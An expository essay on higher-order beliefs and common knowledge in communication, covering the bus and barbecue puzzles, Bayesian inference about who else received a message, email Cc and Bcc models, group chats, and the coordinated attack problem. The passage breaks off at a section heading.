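# Who Else Has Heard? Higher-Order Beliefs and Common Knowledge in Communication Networks

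## What it takes to know that others have heard

Higher-order beliefs are beliefs about other people's beliefs, such as what Ann thinks Bob thinks, or what she thinks he thinks she thinks. They matter most to people who want to act together and would rather do nothing than act alone. Such a person needs to know the news, who else has heard it, and whether those people expect her to act on it. Philosophers and sociologists began to study the problem formally in the 1960s, economists in the 1970s, and computer scientists in the 1980s, mostly under the name "common knowledge".

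In *Rational Ritual*, the political scientist Michael Chwe (2001) imagines two colleagues, here called Ann and Bob, who are separated by the crowd on a packed bus home. Shortly before their usual stop, a mutual friend shouts from the pavement, inviting them both for a drink. Each would enjoy it, but mainly for the other's company, and would rather stay on the bus than get off alone. When the doors open, they must decide separately.

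Several things can keep Ann on the bus. Bob may be asleep and have missed the shout. He may have heard it, but Ann cannot find him in the crowd and so does not know that he heard. Or she may see him raise his head and look around for her, but be unable to tell whether he found her. Then she knows that he heard, but she does not know that he knows that she heard, and he may stay on the bus for fear that she will stay. If their eyes meet as the friend shouts, Ann has none of these doubts.

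How much of this chain Ann needs to know depends on what Bob wants. If the person shouting is Bob's boyfriend, and Bob would get off for him whatever Ann did, then Ann only has to know that Bob heard, not what he thinks about her. The longer chain matters when each person's choice depends on the other's, which economists call a coordination problem.

### States, events and orders of knowledge

A few definitions make these distinctions exact. A *state* is a complete description of everything relevant to the question, and an *event* is a set of states. Koessler (2000), in *Common knowledge and interactive behaviors*, illustrates both with the roll of a die. There are six states, one for each face, and the event "the number is odd" consists of the states one, three and five. A person's information sorts the states into groups whose members she cannot tell apart. She *knows* an event if it holds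 in every state she cannot rule out. Someone who learns only that the die shows less than four therefore knows that it does not show a six, but not whether the number is odd.

In the appendix to his book, Chwe models the bus example with four states: both awake, only Ann awake, only Bob awake, and both asleep. Anyone awake hears the shout, and a sleeper misses it. Suppose first that Ann and Bob face each other, so that whoever is awake can see whether the other is, while a sleeper sees nothing. When both are awake, Ann can rule out the other three states, so she knows that Bob heard. Bob can rule them out as well, so he knows that she knows.

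Suppose Bob now faces away from Ann, so that she can still see him but he cannot see her. When both are awake, Ann still knows that they both are, but Bob can no longer tell "both awake" from "only Bob awake". They both know that Bob heard, but he does not know that Ann knows it.

This reasoning can be repeated because "Ann knows that Bob heard" is itself a set of states (here just one, "both awake") and therefore an event like any other. One can ask whether Bob knows it, then whether Ann knows that Bob knows it, and so on. Knowledge of a plain fact is *first-order*, knowledge of someone's first-order knowledge is *second-order*, and each further "knows that" adds one to the order. Higher-order belief works the same way.

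A fact is *mutual knowledge* in a group if everyone in the group knows it, whether or not they know that the others know it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) describes students who each arrive in class knowing that the instructor will be late, and who may each suppose that nobody else knows. If one student then says openly that the instructor will be late again, each student learns that the others know it too, though nobody learns anything new about the instructor.

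### Common knowledge

A fact is *common knowledge* in a group if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The philosopher David Lewis set out this idea in *Convention* (1969) to explain how people keep to shared practices such as the conventions of a language.

Two or three rungs of this ladder are not as good as all of them, as a puzzle that the mathematician J. E. Littlewood published in 1953 shows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells it as a barbecue. Suppose three diners, Cathy, Jennifer and Mark, all have sauce on their faces. Each can see the other two faces but not their own. The cook announces that at least one of them is messy and that he will ring a bell repeatedly until every messy diner has wiped their face. Nobody moves at the first or second ring. At the third, all three reach for a napkin.

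Before the cook's announcement, all three can see two messy faces, so each already knows that someone is messy and knows that the others know it too. But Cathy does not know that Jennifer knows that Mark knows it. For all Cathy knows, her own face is clean. If it were, Jennifer would see one clean face and one messy one, and could not rule out that her own was clean too. If both were clean, Mark would see no messy faces and would not know that anyone was messy. Once the cook has spoken, the diners can work out how many of them are messy. A single messy diner would wipe at the first ring, and two would wipe at the second. Nobody has wiped by then, so there must be three.

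Robert Aumann's *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976) replaced the endless list with a test that ends. The test starts from the true state and adds every state that Ann cannot rule out there. For each state collected so far, it adds every state that Bob could not rule out if that state were the true one, then does the same for Ann, and continues until no new states appear. An event is common knowledge if it holds in every state collected. Aumann also observed that an event becomes common knowledge when two people are both present at it and see each other there.

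When Ann and Bob are face to face on the bus and both awake, the collection contains only the state it started from, so it is common knowledge that both heard the shout. If Bob's back is turned, the collection grows to include all four states. Bob cannot rule out "only Bob awake". In that state, Ann would be asleep and could not rule out "both asleep", and in "both asleep", Bob could not rule out "only Ann awake". Nothing about who heard the shout is therefore common knowledge, even though both heard it.

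The same idea has a simpler form. An event is *public* if, whenever it happens, everyone in the group knows that it has. For such an event, "it happened" and "everyone knows that it happened" are true in exactly the same states, so they are the same event. Everyone who knows the first therefore knows the second, and the entire list follows from this one step. Conversely, whatever is common knowledge in a group follows from some public event. This is why eye contact can replace an infinite number of messages, and why people who want to be sure of each other look for an occasion that all of them must notice.

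Nobody thinks through an endless list, and Lewis did not suppose that anyone does. He regarded it as a chain of implications that people could draw, whether or not they do. To draw them, people need a suitable basis, such as the moment when Ann's and Bob's eyes met. Each must have reason to believe that the moment occurred. The moment must give each of them reason to believe that the friend has invited them both, and that the other also has reason to believe the moment occurred. Each must also take the other to draw the same conclusions from the same evidence. They can then work out as many further levels of belief as they need.

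A more serious difficulty is that models based on states treat people as though they saw every consequence of what they know and had every possibility in mind beforehand. Koessler concludes that this is reasonable only for a "small world", in which people can weigh all the possibilities in advance. The bus example, with its four states, is a small world, but a town where a rumour is spreading probably isn't. In the town, the results describe what a careful reasoner could infer more than what people do infer.

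### Belief short of certainty

People who depend on messages rarely have knowledge in this strict sense. If there is any chance that a letter was lost, its sender cannot rule out the state in which it was, so she does not know that it arrived, however reliable the post. She can still assign a probability to its arrival and update that probability as evidence comes in.

Bayes' rule tells her how. If H is the hypothesis and E the evidence, then

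P(H given E) = P(E given H) × P(H) / P(E).

Suppose Ann can see only the top of Bob's head above the crowd and thinks there is a 50% chance that he is awake. If he is awake, he will lift his head at the shout nine times in ten. If he is asleep, the lurching of the bus will throw his head up anyway two times in ten. Out of a hundred such rides, Bob is awake and lifts his head on forty-five, and he is asleep but his head goes up on ten. So if Ann sees his head go up, the probability that he heard rises from 0.5 to 45/55, or about 0.82. If his head stays down, the probability falls to 5/45, or about 0.11.

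A person *q-believes* an event if its probability, given her information, is at least q. *Approximate common knowledge revisited* (Morris 1999) gives this definition, with p in place of q. After seeing the head go up, Ann 0.8-believes that Bob heard but does not 0.9-believe it. When q = 1, q-belief is the same as knowledge, provided that every state has some chance of occurring. Replacing "knows" with "q-believes" at every level of the list gives common q-belief, which is weaker than common knowledge and which people can reach over imperfect channels.

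Someone who knows each of two things knows that both are true, but beliefs of this kind do not combine that way. Before a fair die is rolled, a person 0.8-believes that it will not show a one, since the probability of that is 5/6 (about 0.83), and 0.8-believes that it will not show a two for the same reason. But the person does not 0.8-believe that it will show neither, since the probability of that is only 4/6. Being fairly sure about each of several people separately that they have heard is therefore weaker than being fairly sure that all of them have.

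### The joint-action game

How sure people need to be that others have heard depends on what is at stake. Suppose Ann sees an opportunity that she and Bob can only take together, and sends him a message about it. Every message that anyone sends has a *loss probability* of ε = 0.1, independently of the rest, and nothing alerts the sender or the recipient when a message is lost. Ann and Bob face the coordinated attack problem, an old puzzle about two generals who must attack together but can communicate only through messengers whom the enemy may catch.

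A person is *informed* if she has received the message or, like Ann, has seen for herself what it reports. Anyone who is not informed stays out, as the sleeper stays on the bus. An informed person chooses between acting and staying out. Staying out has a payoff of 0. When she acts, she gains M = 1 if everyone who is needed also acts, and loses L = 4 otherwise.

Let p be the probability she gives to the others' joining in. Acting then brings her, on average,

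p × M − (1 − p) × L,

and this is at least zero when p × (L + M) is at least L, that is, when

p ≥ L / (L + M) = 4 / 5 = 0.8.

This is the *confidence threshold*, q. She loses four times as much from a failure as she gains from a success, so she needs at least four successes for every failure. Acting gains her 0.5 on average at a confidence of 0.9, loses her 0.5 at 0.7, and breaks even at 0.8. The threshold depends only on the ratio of L to M, so doubling both would not change it.

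Chwe's numbers for the bus fit the same formula. Getting off together is worth 6 to each colleague, getting off alone 0, and staying on 4 whatever the other does. Compared with staying on, a colleague who gets off gains 2 if the other does too and loses 4 if not, so the threshold is 4/6, or about 0.67. Chwe assumes all four states are equally likely, so when Bob's back is turned, he thinks the probability that Ann is awake is one half. Getting off would be worth at most 3 to him on average, less than the 4 he gets by staying, so he stays.

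The threshold applies to the probability that others will *act*, which can be far lower than the probability that they have heard. A recipient deciding whether to act must therefore answer three questions in order, because each answer depends on the one before. The first is who else has heard. Her evidence is the *channel*, the means by which the message reached her, including who else it reaches and what she can see of that, and the *route*, the sequence of people who passed it on. The second is what those people think about her, including whether they believe she has heard and what they believe she thinks of them. The third is whether all this is enough, which she answers by estimating how likely it is that everyone needed will act and comparing that probability with q. Someone deciding whether to join tomorrow's rally, an example from *Elevating Common Knowledge* (Chwe 2015), faces the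 same questions. She wants to know whether others will be there, so she needs to know that they have heard of it and that they know others have.

When both are awake on the bus and Bob's back is turned, Ann can answer all three questions. She can see that Bob is awake, so she is certain he has heard. Bob can't see whether she is awake, so he gives her only an even chance of having heard. That is too low for him to get off, so Ann is certain he will stay on, and she stays on too.

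Even when the two face each other and both are awake, they may not get off the bus together. Getting off together is an equilibrium, meaning that neither would want to change their choice given the other's. But staying on together is also an equilibrium. If Ann expects Bob to ride home and he expects the same of her, each is right to stay on.

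## Working out who else has heard from how the message arrived

On the bus, Ann could look round for Bob, but someone who gets a message on her phone often cannot see who else got it and has to infer this from her own delivery. She can start by listing the channels through which the message could have come, with the prior probability of each. She multiplies each probability by the chance that the channel would have reached her, then divides each product by the sum of them all. By Bayes' rule, this gives the probability that the message came through each channel, and she can then look at who else each channel reaches.

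Suppose an organiser has a list of ten people, including Ann and Bob. Ann thinks there is a 0.2 chance that the organiser writes to all ten, and a 0.8 chance that she picks one of them at random and writes to that person alone. A message arrives that would look the same in either case. Leaving losses aside for the moment, a message to everyone was certain to reach Ann, while a message to one person had a one-in-ten chance of going to her. The products are 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 and 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, so the probability that the organiser wrote to everyone is

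0.2 / (0.2 + 0.08) = 0.2 / 0.28 = 0.71.

Out of a hundred announcements, Ann would get all twenty that went to everyone and about eight of the eighty that went to one person. So about twenty of every twenty-eight announcements she sees would be public, even though most announcements are private.

Losses leave this figure alone, since they shrink both products by the same factor of 0.9. They matter once Ann turns from the channel to the people on it. Even if the organiser wrote to everyone, Bob's copy had a 0.1 chance of going astray, so Ann's belief that Bob has heard is 0.71 × 0.9 = 0.64. Before her own copy arrived, it was 0.25. Her belief that all nine others have heard is 0.71 × 0.9⁹, or only 0.28. (These figures assume that copies fail independently, which would be wrong if a server outage could stop them all.)

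Ann's copy is evidence about what Bob received only because the organiser made a single decision about what to send them both. *Who Says What* (2026), a game-theoretic model of private messages between neighbours in a network, has no such link, because each person's information is independent of everyone else's. A message from a neighbour therefore changes the recipient's beliefs about that neighbour's information, but she keeps her prior beliefs about people who are not her neighbours.

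Statisticians call the over-representation of large audiences *size bias*. Arratia and Goldstein's *Size bias, sampling, the waiting time paradox, and infinite divisibility* (2010) introduces it with a survey that asks students how many people sat at their lunch table. Twenty per cent ate alone, thirty per cent in pairs, thirty per cent in threes and twenty per cent in fours. A hundred such students would occupy 20 + 15 + 10 + 5 = 50 tables, so forty per cent of the tables had one person, even though only twenty per cent of the students ate alone. The percentages differ because a table of four has four times as many chances of turning up in the survey as a table of one.

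The same formula covers messages. If a share P(k) of all messages go to k people, the share of *received* messages that went to k people is

k × P(k) / (average audience).

The organiser's messages reach 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.8 people on average, and 10 × 0.2 / 2.8 is again 0.71. But the average recipient has a message that went to 7.4 people.

In networks, this effect appears as the friendship paradox, the finding that people's friends have more friends on average than they do. Lee and Jo (2026), in *Friendship paradoxes in networks*, explain that someone with many friends is on many people's lists of friends. Suppose one person has four friends, who have no other friends. The five people have 1.6 friends each on average. But a person chosen by picking a friendship at random, and then one of the two people in it at random, has 2.5 friends on average. If people pass news on to all their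 friends, whoever told Ann is therefore likely to have told more people than a typical member of the network would.

### Wrong priors and unnoticed selection

The message multiplies the odds that the organiser wrote to everyone by ten, from 1:4 to 10:4. It also multiplies any error in the prior odds by ten. Ann would have ended with a probability of 0.17 if she had started at 0.02 instead of 0.2, and 0.91 if she had started at 0.5.

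Ann could easily get the prior wrong by estimating it from her own inbox. If she goes back over the organiser's old messages and asks who else got them, she will find that about 71% of those she received went to everyone. That figure already includes the size bias, just as the students' answers did. If she mistakes it for the share of all announcements that went to everyone and multiplies the odds by ten again, she will get a probability of 0.96.

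Ann may also be wrong about how the organiser chooses whom to message privately. If the organiser sends half of her private messages to Ann, the probability that this one went to everyone is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5), or 0.33. If the organiser writes privately only to Ann, the message was certain to reach Ann through either channel, and the probability stays at 0.2. Close friends of a sender would often have heard either way, so hearing tells them little about who else has heard.

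Grünwald and Halpern, in *Updating Probabilities*, trace such mistakes to a list of states that leaves out how the information reached the person. If Ann distinguishes only "to everyone" from "to one person", receiving a message is consistent with both and seems to give her no information. If she also distinguishes whom the organiser picked, there are eleven states. The organiser wrote to everyone in one of them, which has probability 0.2, and to one particular person in each of the other ten, which have probability 0.08 each. Ann's message rules out the nine states in which the organiser wrote only to someone else, so the odds that everyone was told are 0.2 to 0.08.

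Ann can make the same mistake when someone tells her outright who has heard. Suppose she knows that exactly two of Bob, Clare and Daniel have heard, and thinks each pair equally likely, so that Bob has heard with probability 2/3. She asks the organiser to name someone other than Bob who has heard, and the answer is "Clare". The pair is now either Bob and Clare or Clare and Daniel, but Ann would be wrong to put Bob's probability at 1/2 just because two pairs remain. It depends on how the organiser chooses a name when both Clare and Daniel have heard. If she chooses at random, she is half as likely to say "Clare" when the pair is Clare and Daniel as when it is Bob and Clare, so Bob's probability is still 2/3. If she says "Daniel" whenever she can, her answer shows that Daniel has not heard and that Bob has.

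This is the puzzle of three prisoners and a jailer in another setting. Updating on what a message says while ignoring how the sender chose it is correct only if the sender was equally likely to send that message in every state consistent with it. Grünwald and Halpern, who discuss the puzzle, show that this condition seldom holds.

Ann may not know how the organiser chooses who gets a private message. If s is the chance that a private message would go to Ann, the probability that this one went to everyone is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8s), which can be anything from 0.2 to 1. For this situation, *Robust Probability Updating* (2015) proposes treating the problem as a game against a quizmaster who decides what to reveal. The recipient picks the update that minimises her largest expected loss. That limit on her expected loss holds whatever rule the sender follows, even if the sender isn't trying to work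 against her. Ann loses most by acting alone, so her worst case is a probability of 0.2.

### What the route reveals

Some messages show how they travelled. De Jaegher and Rosenkranz (2009), in *Three is a crowd*, study groups whose members forward emails to one another and gain from a joint action only if all of them take part. A recipient can scroll down a forwarded email to see everyone it passed through. What she can infer about the rest of the group depends on the pattern of messages.

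In this example, person 1 sees an opportunity and wants persons 2 and 3 to hear of it. In a star, 1 writes to each of them separately. In a line, 1 writes to 2, who always passes the message on to 3. All three know which pattern they are using, and each message has the usual 0.1 chance of getting lost.

In the star, 2's copy is no evidence of whether 3's arrived, so 2 believes with probability 0.9 that 3 has heard, and 3 believes the same of 2. In the line, 3 is certain that 2 has heard, however unreliable the messages are, because the news could reach 3 only through 2. Person 2 believes with probability only 0.9 that 3 has heard, since sending a message does not show that it arrived. De Jaegher and Rosenkranz note that in longer lines, the person in position X can be sure that the X − 1 people before her have heard. The third person in a line of five is certain that the first two have heard,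 and believes with probability 0.9 that the fourth has and 0.81 that the fifth has.

Now suppose that 3 cannot see the route and thinks the star and the line equally likely. She would receive the message with probability 0.9 in the star and 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 in the line, or 0.855 on average. Both 2 and 3 receive it with probability 0.81 in either pattern. Given that 3 has it, the probability that 2 has it too is therefore

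0.81 / 0.855 = 0.947.

The message's arrival also makes the star slightly more likely than the line, at 0.53 to 0.47, because the message crosses one fewer link to reach 3 in the star. If 3 thought that 2 forwards messages only half the time, the probability of the star would rise to 0.69, and her belief that 2 has heard would fall to 0.93.

The same reasoning gives second-order beliefs. The table shows what 2 and 3 believe once each has received the message, assuming that 2 always knows the pattern and whether 3 can see it.

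| Belief | Star | Line | Star or line, but 3 cannot tell which |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2's belief that 3 has heard | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 3's belief that 2 has heard | 0.9 | 1 | 0.947 |
| 3's belief that 2 gives 0.9 to 3's having heard | 0.9 | 1 | 0.947 |
| 2's belief that 3 is certain that 2 has heard | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |

The second and third rows are the same because 2, if she has heard, always gives probability 0.9 to 3 having heard. So 3 doubts only whether 2 has the message, and moving up a level adds no further doubt. The last row shows that hiding the route affects 2 as well. In a line whose route is visible, 2 gives probability 0.9 to 3 being certain that she has heard. If 2 knows that 3 cannot see the route, she knows that 3 will be at most 0.947 sure, even though she herself knows that they are in a line.

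### Cc, forwarding and blind copies

An email's headers show much about who else received it, but the sender can hide some recipients. Sietsma and Apt (2011), in *Common Knowledge in Email Exchanges*, work out what the people involved can know. In their model, every email reaches all its recipients simultaneously. Each recipient sees the sender and the ordinary recipients (in practice, those on the To and Cc lines), but not who received blind copies (Bcc), apart from herself if she did. Only the sender knows the full list of recipients. A forwarded email includes the original message unaltered, but not its Bcc list.

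Suppose Ann emails Bob and Clare and blind-copies Daniel. It is then common knowledge among Ann, Bob and Clare that she sent the message, because each of them can see all three names. Ann and Daniel have common knowledge of this too, and that Daniel received a copy. Bob and Clare don't know about Daniel's copy. If Bob now forwards the email to Emma, it becomes common knowledge between Bob and Emma that Ann, Bob and Clare have common knowledge of the original. Each further forward adds another level of common knowledge about the one before, usually for a different group.

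In the organiser example, if Ann sees all ten names on the Cc line, she gives probability 0.9 to each of the others having heard, and she knows that any of them who opens the email can make the same estimate about her. If she sees only her own name, she can be sure the message was private only if the organiser never hides a large audience. Suppose that half of the organiser's messages to everyone go out as ten separate emails, each showing a single address. Before the email arrived, the probability of such a hidden broadcast was 0.1, against 0.08 for a private message to Ann, so she still gives probability 0.56 to the message having gone to everyone.

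It may seem that enough forwarding must eventually produce common knowledge. Sietsma and Apt show that it need not, using an exchange among four people, whom this account calls Ann, Bob, Clare and Daniel:

1. Clare emails Ann and Daniel.
2. Ann forwards Clare's email to Bob.
3. Bob forwards Ann's email to Clare and Daniel, and blind-copies Ann.
4. Ann forwards Bob's email to Clare and Daniel, and blind-copies Bob.

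All four have now seen Clare's email, and each knows that the others have, but it is not common knowledge that she sent it. Clare cannot see whether Ann blind-copied Bob on the fourth email. If Ann did not, Bob cannot rule out that she never sent it. If Ann never sent the fourth email, Clare cannot tell whether Bob blind-copied Ann on the third. If he did not, Ann cannot rule out that there was no third email. If there was none, Clare cannot rule out that Ann never wrote to Bob, and if Ann never did, Bob does not know that Clare emailed anyone. So five levels of knowledge hold, but the sixth fails, because Clare does not know that Bob knows that Clare knows that Ann knows that Clare knows that Bob knows of her email.

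A group of three or more has common knowledge that someone sent a message if and only if some email lists every member as the sender or a visible recipient, and that email either is the message or contains it as a forward. For two people, it is also enough that one sent such an email with the other on blind copy. Ann could have met the condition by addressing her last forward openly to Bob as well as to Clare and Daniel. In a talk, Sietsma (2011) gave the same remedy of forwarding the message once more with the whole group on Cc.

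Common knowledge of exactly *who* received an email is much rarer. A recipient can never rule out that the sender blind-copied an outsider. A group of three or more can therefore have common knowledge of the complete list only if the email went to everybody in the model. The group must also share emails that show that every blind-copied person received the message. This result depends on the assumption that emails cannot describe their own recipients. In practice, Ann could write to everyone, "I blind-copied Daniel and nobody else", and they would know the list if they believed her.

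Recipients can also reveal a blind copy by accident. Suppose Ann emails Bob and blind-copies Clare, and Bob and Clare each forward the email to Daniel. The original does not list Clare as a recipient, but she forwarded it directly, so Daniel can infer that Ann blind-copied her. Bob still does not know. If Clare had used "reply all", Bob would have found out too.

When Ann emails Bob and blind-copies Clare, Clare can be sure that only Ann knows Clare has the message, as long as Clare stays silent and nobody forwards the message to her. Clare could not be sure of this if Ann had written to Bob and then forwarded the email to her, since Ann might have blind-copied Bob on the forward or sent the forward on to him afterwards. Here too, the model assumes that Ann cannot tell Bob about the blind copy.

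An email can also arrive without being read. Sietsma and Apt mention a variant in which an email gives its recipient only potential knowledge of what it contains. Her knowledge becomes definitive when she forwards the email, because only then can others be certain that she read it. A name on the Cc line is therefore weaker evidence that someone read the message than a name in the chain of forwards below it.

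### Groups that know only themselves

Chat groups and mailing lists add a further difficulty, because people usually know who is in their own groups but little about other groups. *Common Knowledge in Interaction Structures* (Apt, Witzel and Zvesper, 2009) models this with groups in which any member can send a message to the whole group at once. Each fact belongs to one person, who alone knows at the start whether it is true. The paper compares the case where everyone knows all the groups with the case where each person knows only the groups they belong to.

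Suppose Daniel shares a chat with Clare, Clare with Bob, and Bob with Ann. Daniel's news passes along this line to Ann. If Ann knows which chats exist, she knows that Clare has heard, because Bob could not have learned the news from anyone else. If she knows only about her own chat with Bob, she cannot be sure about Clare, because for all she knows Daniel told Bob directly. In the model, not knowing the groups has the same effect as treating every possible group as real.

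Even when Ann knows the chats, and so knows that Clare has heard, Clare does not know that Ann has, since Bob may have kept the news to himself. Forwarding makes this asymmetry possible. Apt and colleagues prove that if people can only report their own facts, one person can know that another knows such a fact only if a single message containing it went to a group that includes them both. The fact is then common knowledge between the two. With forwarding, people can know that others know a fact without reaching common knowledge, which still requires a message to the whole group.

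Sometimes a recipient can tell that somebody else has heard but not who. Suppose Daniel has separate chats with Clare and Emma, each of them has a chat with Bob, and Bob has one with Ann. When Daniel's news reaches Ann, she knows that Clare or Emma has heard it, but not which. If Daniel's only chat had been a group chat with Clare and Emma, Ann would know that both had heard it.

In the first case, Ann can assign probabilities based on how Daniel spread the news. If he picked Clare or Emma at random and told only her, the probability is 0.5 for each that she has heard. If he sent the news to both, and each was to pass it on to Bob, with the usual 0.1 chance of loss at every step, the probability is 0.92 for each and 0.83 that both have heard. In both scenarios, Ann is certain that at least one of them has heard.

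A complete map of the groups also shows who has *not* heard. If Ann, Bob and Clare can communicate only through one joint chat, and Clare has posted nothing, it is common knowledge among them that Bob does not know her news. No message is needed to establish this. If Clare might have a private chat with Bob, Ann can no longer conclude that he has not heard.

Messaging services usually give recipients less information. WhatsApp puts a double arrow on messages that have been forwarded many times, which it says shows that they did not originate from a close contact. A Loughborough University study of these labels reports that not all users understand what they are for. If Ann does, she learns from a double arrow that many people have received the message, but not whether Bob is one of them.

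The lack of a label is weak evidence that few people have heard. *Don't Break the Chain*, an analysis of about 10 million messages from 1,101 public WhatsApp groups for political discussion in Brazil, found that 59% of duplicates of content labeled "forwarded many times" did not carry the label. Suppose Ann thinks there is a 0.2 chance that a message is circulating widely. If 59% of widely circulating messages reach her without the label, and other messages never carry it, then seeing no label lowers that chance only to 0.13.

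*Source Detection in Complex Networks* (2026) distinguishes a forwarding count that gives the number of steps along one chain from one that gives a total over several copies. The number of steps is evidence of how far a message has travelled, but the total cannot identify a single route.

### Several copies of the same news

When Ann gets the same news more than once, she should ask how likely the whole set of copies would be under each channel, because treating each copy as new evidence that others have heard can count the same evidence twice. Four variations on the organiser example show how much the answer depends on where the second copy came from.

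Once the organiser's message has appeared on Ann's phone, it is certain to appear on her laptop too, whoever else was on the list. So seeing it on both leaves the probability that the organiser wrote to everyone at 0.71. Multiplying the odds by ten a second time would give 0.96, the same wrong figure Ann would get by taking her prior from her inbox.

If the organiser sends the message again the next day to the same audience, Ann learns nothing more about who is in that audience, but everyone in it gets a second chance to receive the message. If Bob is in it, the probability that he has heard rises from 0.9 to 0.99, so Ann's belief that he has heard rises from 0.64 to 0.71.

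If two organisers share the list of ten and each decides independently whom to tell, Ann has two separate pieces of evidence when she hears from both. The probability that at least one of them wrote to everyone is 1 − 0.286² ≈ 0.92, and her belief that Bob has heard is 0.87.

If Bob forwards Ann the copy he received directly from the organiser, this second copy is very informative because both copies came from one sending. The organiser must have written to everyone, since writing to one person could not have reached both Ann and Bob. Ann is now certain that Bob has heard, and she assigns a probability of 0.9 to each of the others having heard. But if the organiser sometimes writes to three or four people, Bob's copy shows only that she wrote to more than one person.

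Forwards from different people can share a source. Suppose Clare and Daniel each forward Ann a notice that both got from Emma. Each copy shows that its sender has heard. But both copies come from Emma's one notice, so Ann should not count them as two notices when judging whether other people on Emma's list have heard. The same problem arises in networks of trust, where a person judges a stranger by what her contacts report. *Flow-based reputation with uncertainty* (2014) shows that if two chains of reports share their first link, combining them as though they were independent counts that link twice.

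Extra copies of a story can show who has seen it even when they give no further reason to believe it. Wittgenstein imagined a man who doubts a newspaper report and buys a second copy of the same paper to check it. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) adds that two newspapers relying on the same wire report would give him more evidence than two copies of one paper, but less than two independent reports. If the man instead sees his neighbour holding the same paper, he has good reason to think that his neighbour has seen the report, but no more reason to believe it.

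To make these distinctions, people have to remember where each copy came from, and often they do not. *Influence of Repetition through Limited Recall* (2022) explains double counting with a model in which each source repeats one signal at random times and the receiver loses track of who sent what. A person who remembers reading the news five times but forgets that all five copies came from the same chat group is likely to overestimate how many people outside that group have heard it.

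## Reading confirmations and silence between two people

In Sietsma and Apt's model, a single email could create common knowledge because every email reached all its recipients at the same moment. Most messages have no such guarantee. When Ann writes to Bob, she cannot see whether her message arrives, so she has to judge from what he sends back or from his silence.

### The coordinated attack problem

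The coordinated attack problem, which the computer scientist Jim Gray introduced in 1978, is the strictest form of this difficulty. Two generals have camped their divisions on two hilltops, with the enemy in the valley between them. They have no plan yet, and neither will attack unless he is sure that the other will. Their messenger needs an hour for each crossing and may not get through, though on this night he happens to get through every time. In *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, Halpern and Moses (1990) prove that the generals can still never agree on an attack, however long they exchange messages.

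Suppose General A proposes an attack at dawn and the messenger reaches General B. B now knows of the plan, but A does not know that B knows, so A will not attack without a confirmation. When the confirmation arrives, A knows that B knows. But B cannot tell whether it arrived, so he does not know that A knows that B knows, and he will not attack until he hears from A again. Each delivered message adds at most one level of knowledge, and the sender of the latest message is always unsure whether it arrived.

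No cleverer exchange would help. Suppose some set of rules guaranteed a joint attack, and take the smallest number of delivered messages after which the generals attack. This number cannot be zero, because B would not know of any plan. So there is a last message, and its sender attacks without knowing whether it arrived. Under the rules, neither general ever attacks alone, so the other must attack even if the message is lost. The generals would then attack after one fewer delivered message, which contradicts the choice of the smallest number.

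Halpern and Moses prove a more general result for any fact and any group of two or more. They assume that messages can stop arriving at any point, and that someone who hears nothing can never rule out that the others have heard nothing either. Under these conditions, a fact is common knowledge after an exchange of messages only if it would have been common knowledge at that time had no message arrived. The proof removes the delivered messages one by one, starting with the last. Someone other than the recipient of the removed message sees the same thing with or without it. When a group has common knowledge of a fact, each member knows that it does, so a fact that is common knowledge with the message is also common knowledge without it. The same argument applies to each earlier message until none are left.

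People can still gain common knowledge without messages. If everyone can see the same clock, then at five o'clock it becomes common knowledge that it is five o'clock.

The three messy diners at the barbecue needed only three levels of knowledge to reach for their napkins. The generals can also gain three levels, and many more, if enough messages get through. But a guaranteed joint attack requires common knowledge of the attack, which no finite number of levels provides.

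### Messages that always arrive, but not on time

Common knowledge can fail even if no message ever gets lost. Suppose Ann's message to Bob always arrives either at once or after exactly one minute, and both of them know this. She sends it at noon without writing the time on it. At 12:01, she can be sure that Bob has it. Bob can't tell whether the message arrived at once, and if it did, Ann won't be sure he has it until a minute later. So he has to wait a minute after receiving it to know that she knows he has it. As far as Ann knows, he may have received it at 12:01, so she has to wait until 12:02 to know that he knows this. Every further round of "Ann knows that Bob knows" takes another minute, so it never becomes common knowledge that Bob has the message.

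The uncertain delivery time causes the trouble, since even a slow message can create common knowledge if its timing is known. If every message took exactly one minute, news sent at noon would be common knowledge at 12:01. It would also be common knowledge by then if Ann and Bob had perfectly matching clocks and she had written "sent at noon" at the top. Halpern and Moses point out that real clocks and delivery times are never quite exact, so strictly speaking people can never gain common knowledge of anything new, even from a public announcement.

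This looks like a paradox, since people and computers coordinate all the time. Halpern and Moses reply that people need common knowledge to act at exactly the same instant, which they seldom have to do. Their paper defines three weaker states of knowledge that support looser kinds of coordination.

| State of knowledge | When each person knows | What the group can do | Messages that can create it |
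|---|---|---|---|
| Common knowledge | At the same instant | Act at exactly the same time | Messages with a fixed delay, or dated messages and identical clocks |
| ε-common knowledge (here ε is a length of time) | Within a fixed window of time | Act within that window of one another | Messages that always arrive, with delays that vary by no more than the window |
| Eventual common knowledge | Sooner or later | Each act sooner or later | Messages that always arrive, however late |
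| Timestamped common knowledge | When her own clock shows an agreed time | Act at that time by their own clocks | Messages that always arrive within a known time, and clocks that differ by a known amount at most |

Each state in the table is about itself as well as the fact. For example, if a group has eventual common knowledge of a fact, everyone will sooner or later know both the fact and that the group has eventual common knowledge of it.

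None of this helps the generals, because their messenger may never arrive. Halpern and Moses show that when messages can get lost, a group that exchanges them can reach eventual common knowledge of a fact only if it would also have done so with no messages getting through. So the generals cannot even guarantee that if one attacks, the other will eventually join him, though they may be able to make it very likely.

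In *Common Knowledge, Regained*, Gonczarowski and Moses (2023) propose a definition of common knowledge that does not require people to learn things simultaneously. They tie each person's knowledge to an event in her own life. A message is common knowledge between Ann as she sends it and Bob as he receives it if Ann knows when she sends it that Bob will know when he receives it that she knew it when she sent it, and so on without end. This holds whenever neither event ever occurs without the other, however far apart in time they are. One of their examples is a note that a carrier pigeon takes seven to eight hours to deliver, provided that pigeons always arrive.

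In another of their examples, two generals want to attack at sundown, and each needs at least an hour to prepare. Around noon, one learns that conditions will be good and sends an emissary who is certain to arrive in one to two hours. Neither general has an accurate clock, so under the usual definition they have no common knowledge before sundown. Under the new definition they have it in time, and the first can safely start preparing when the emissary leaves and the second when the emissary arrives. If the emissary could leave without ever arriving, the new definition would not help.

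### The electronic mail game

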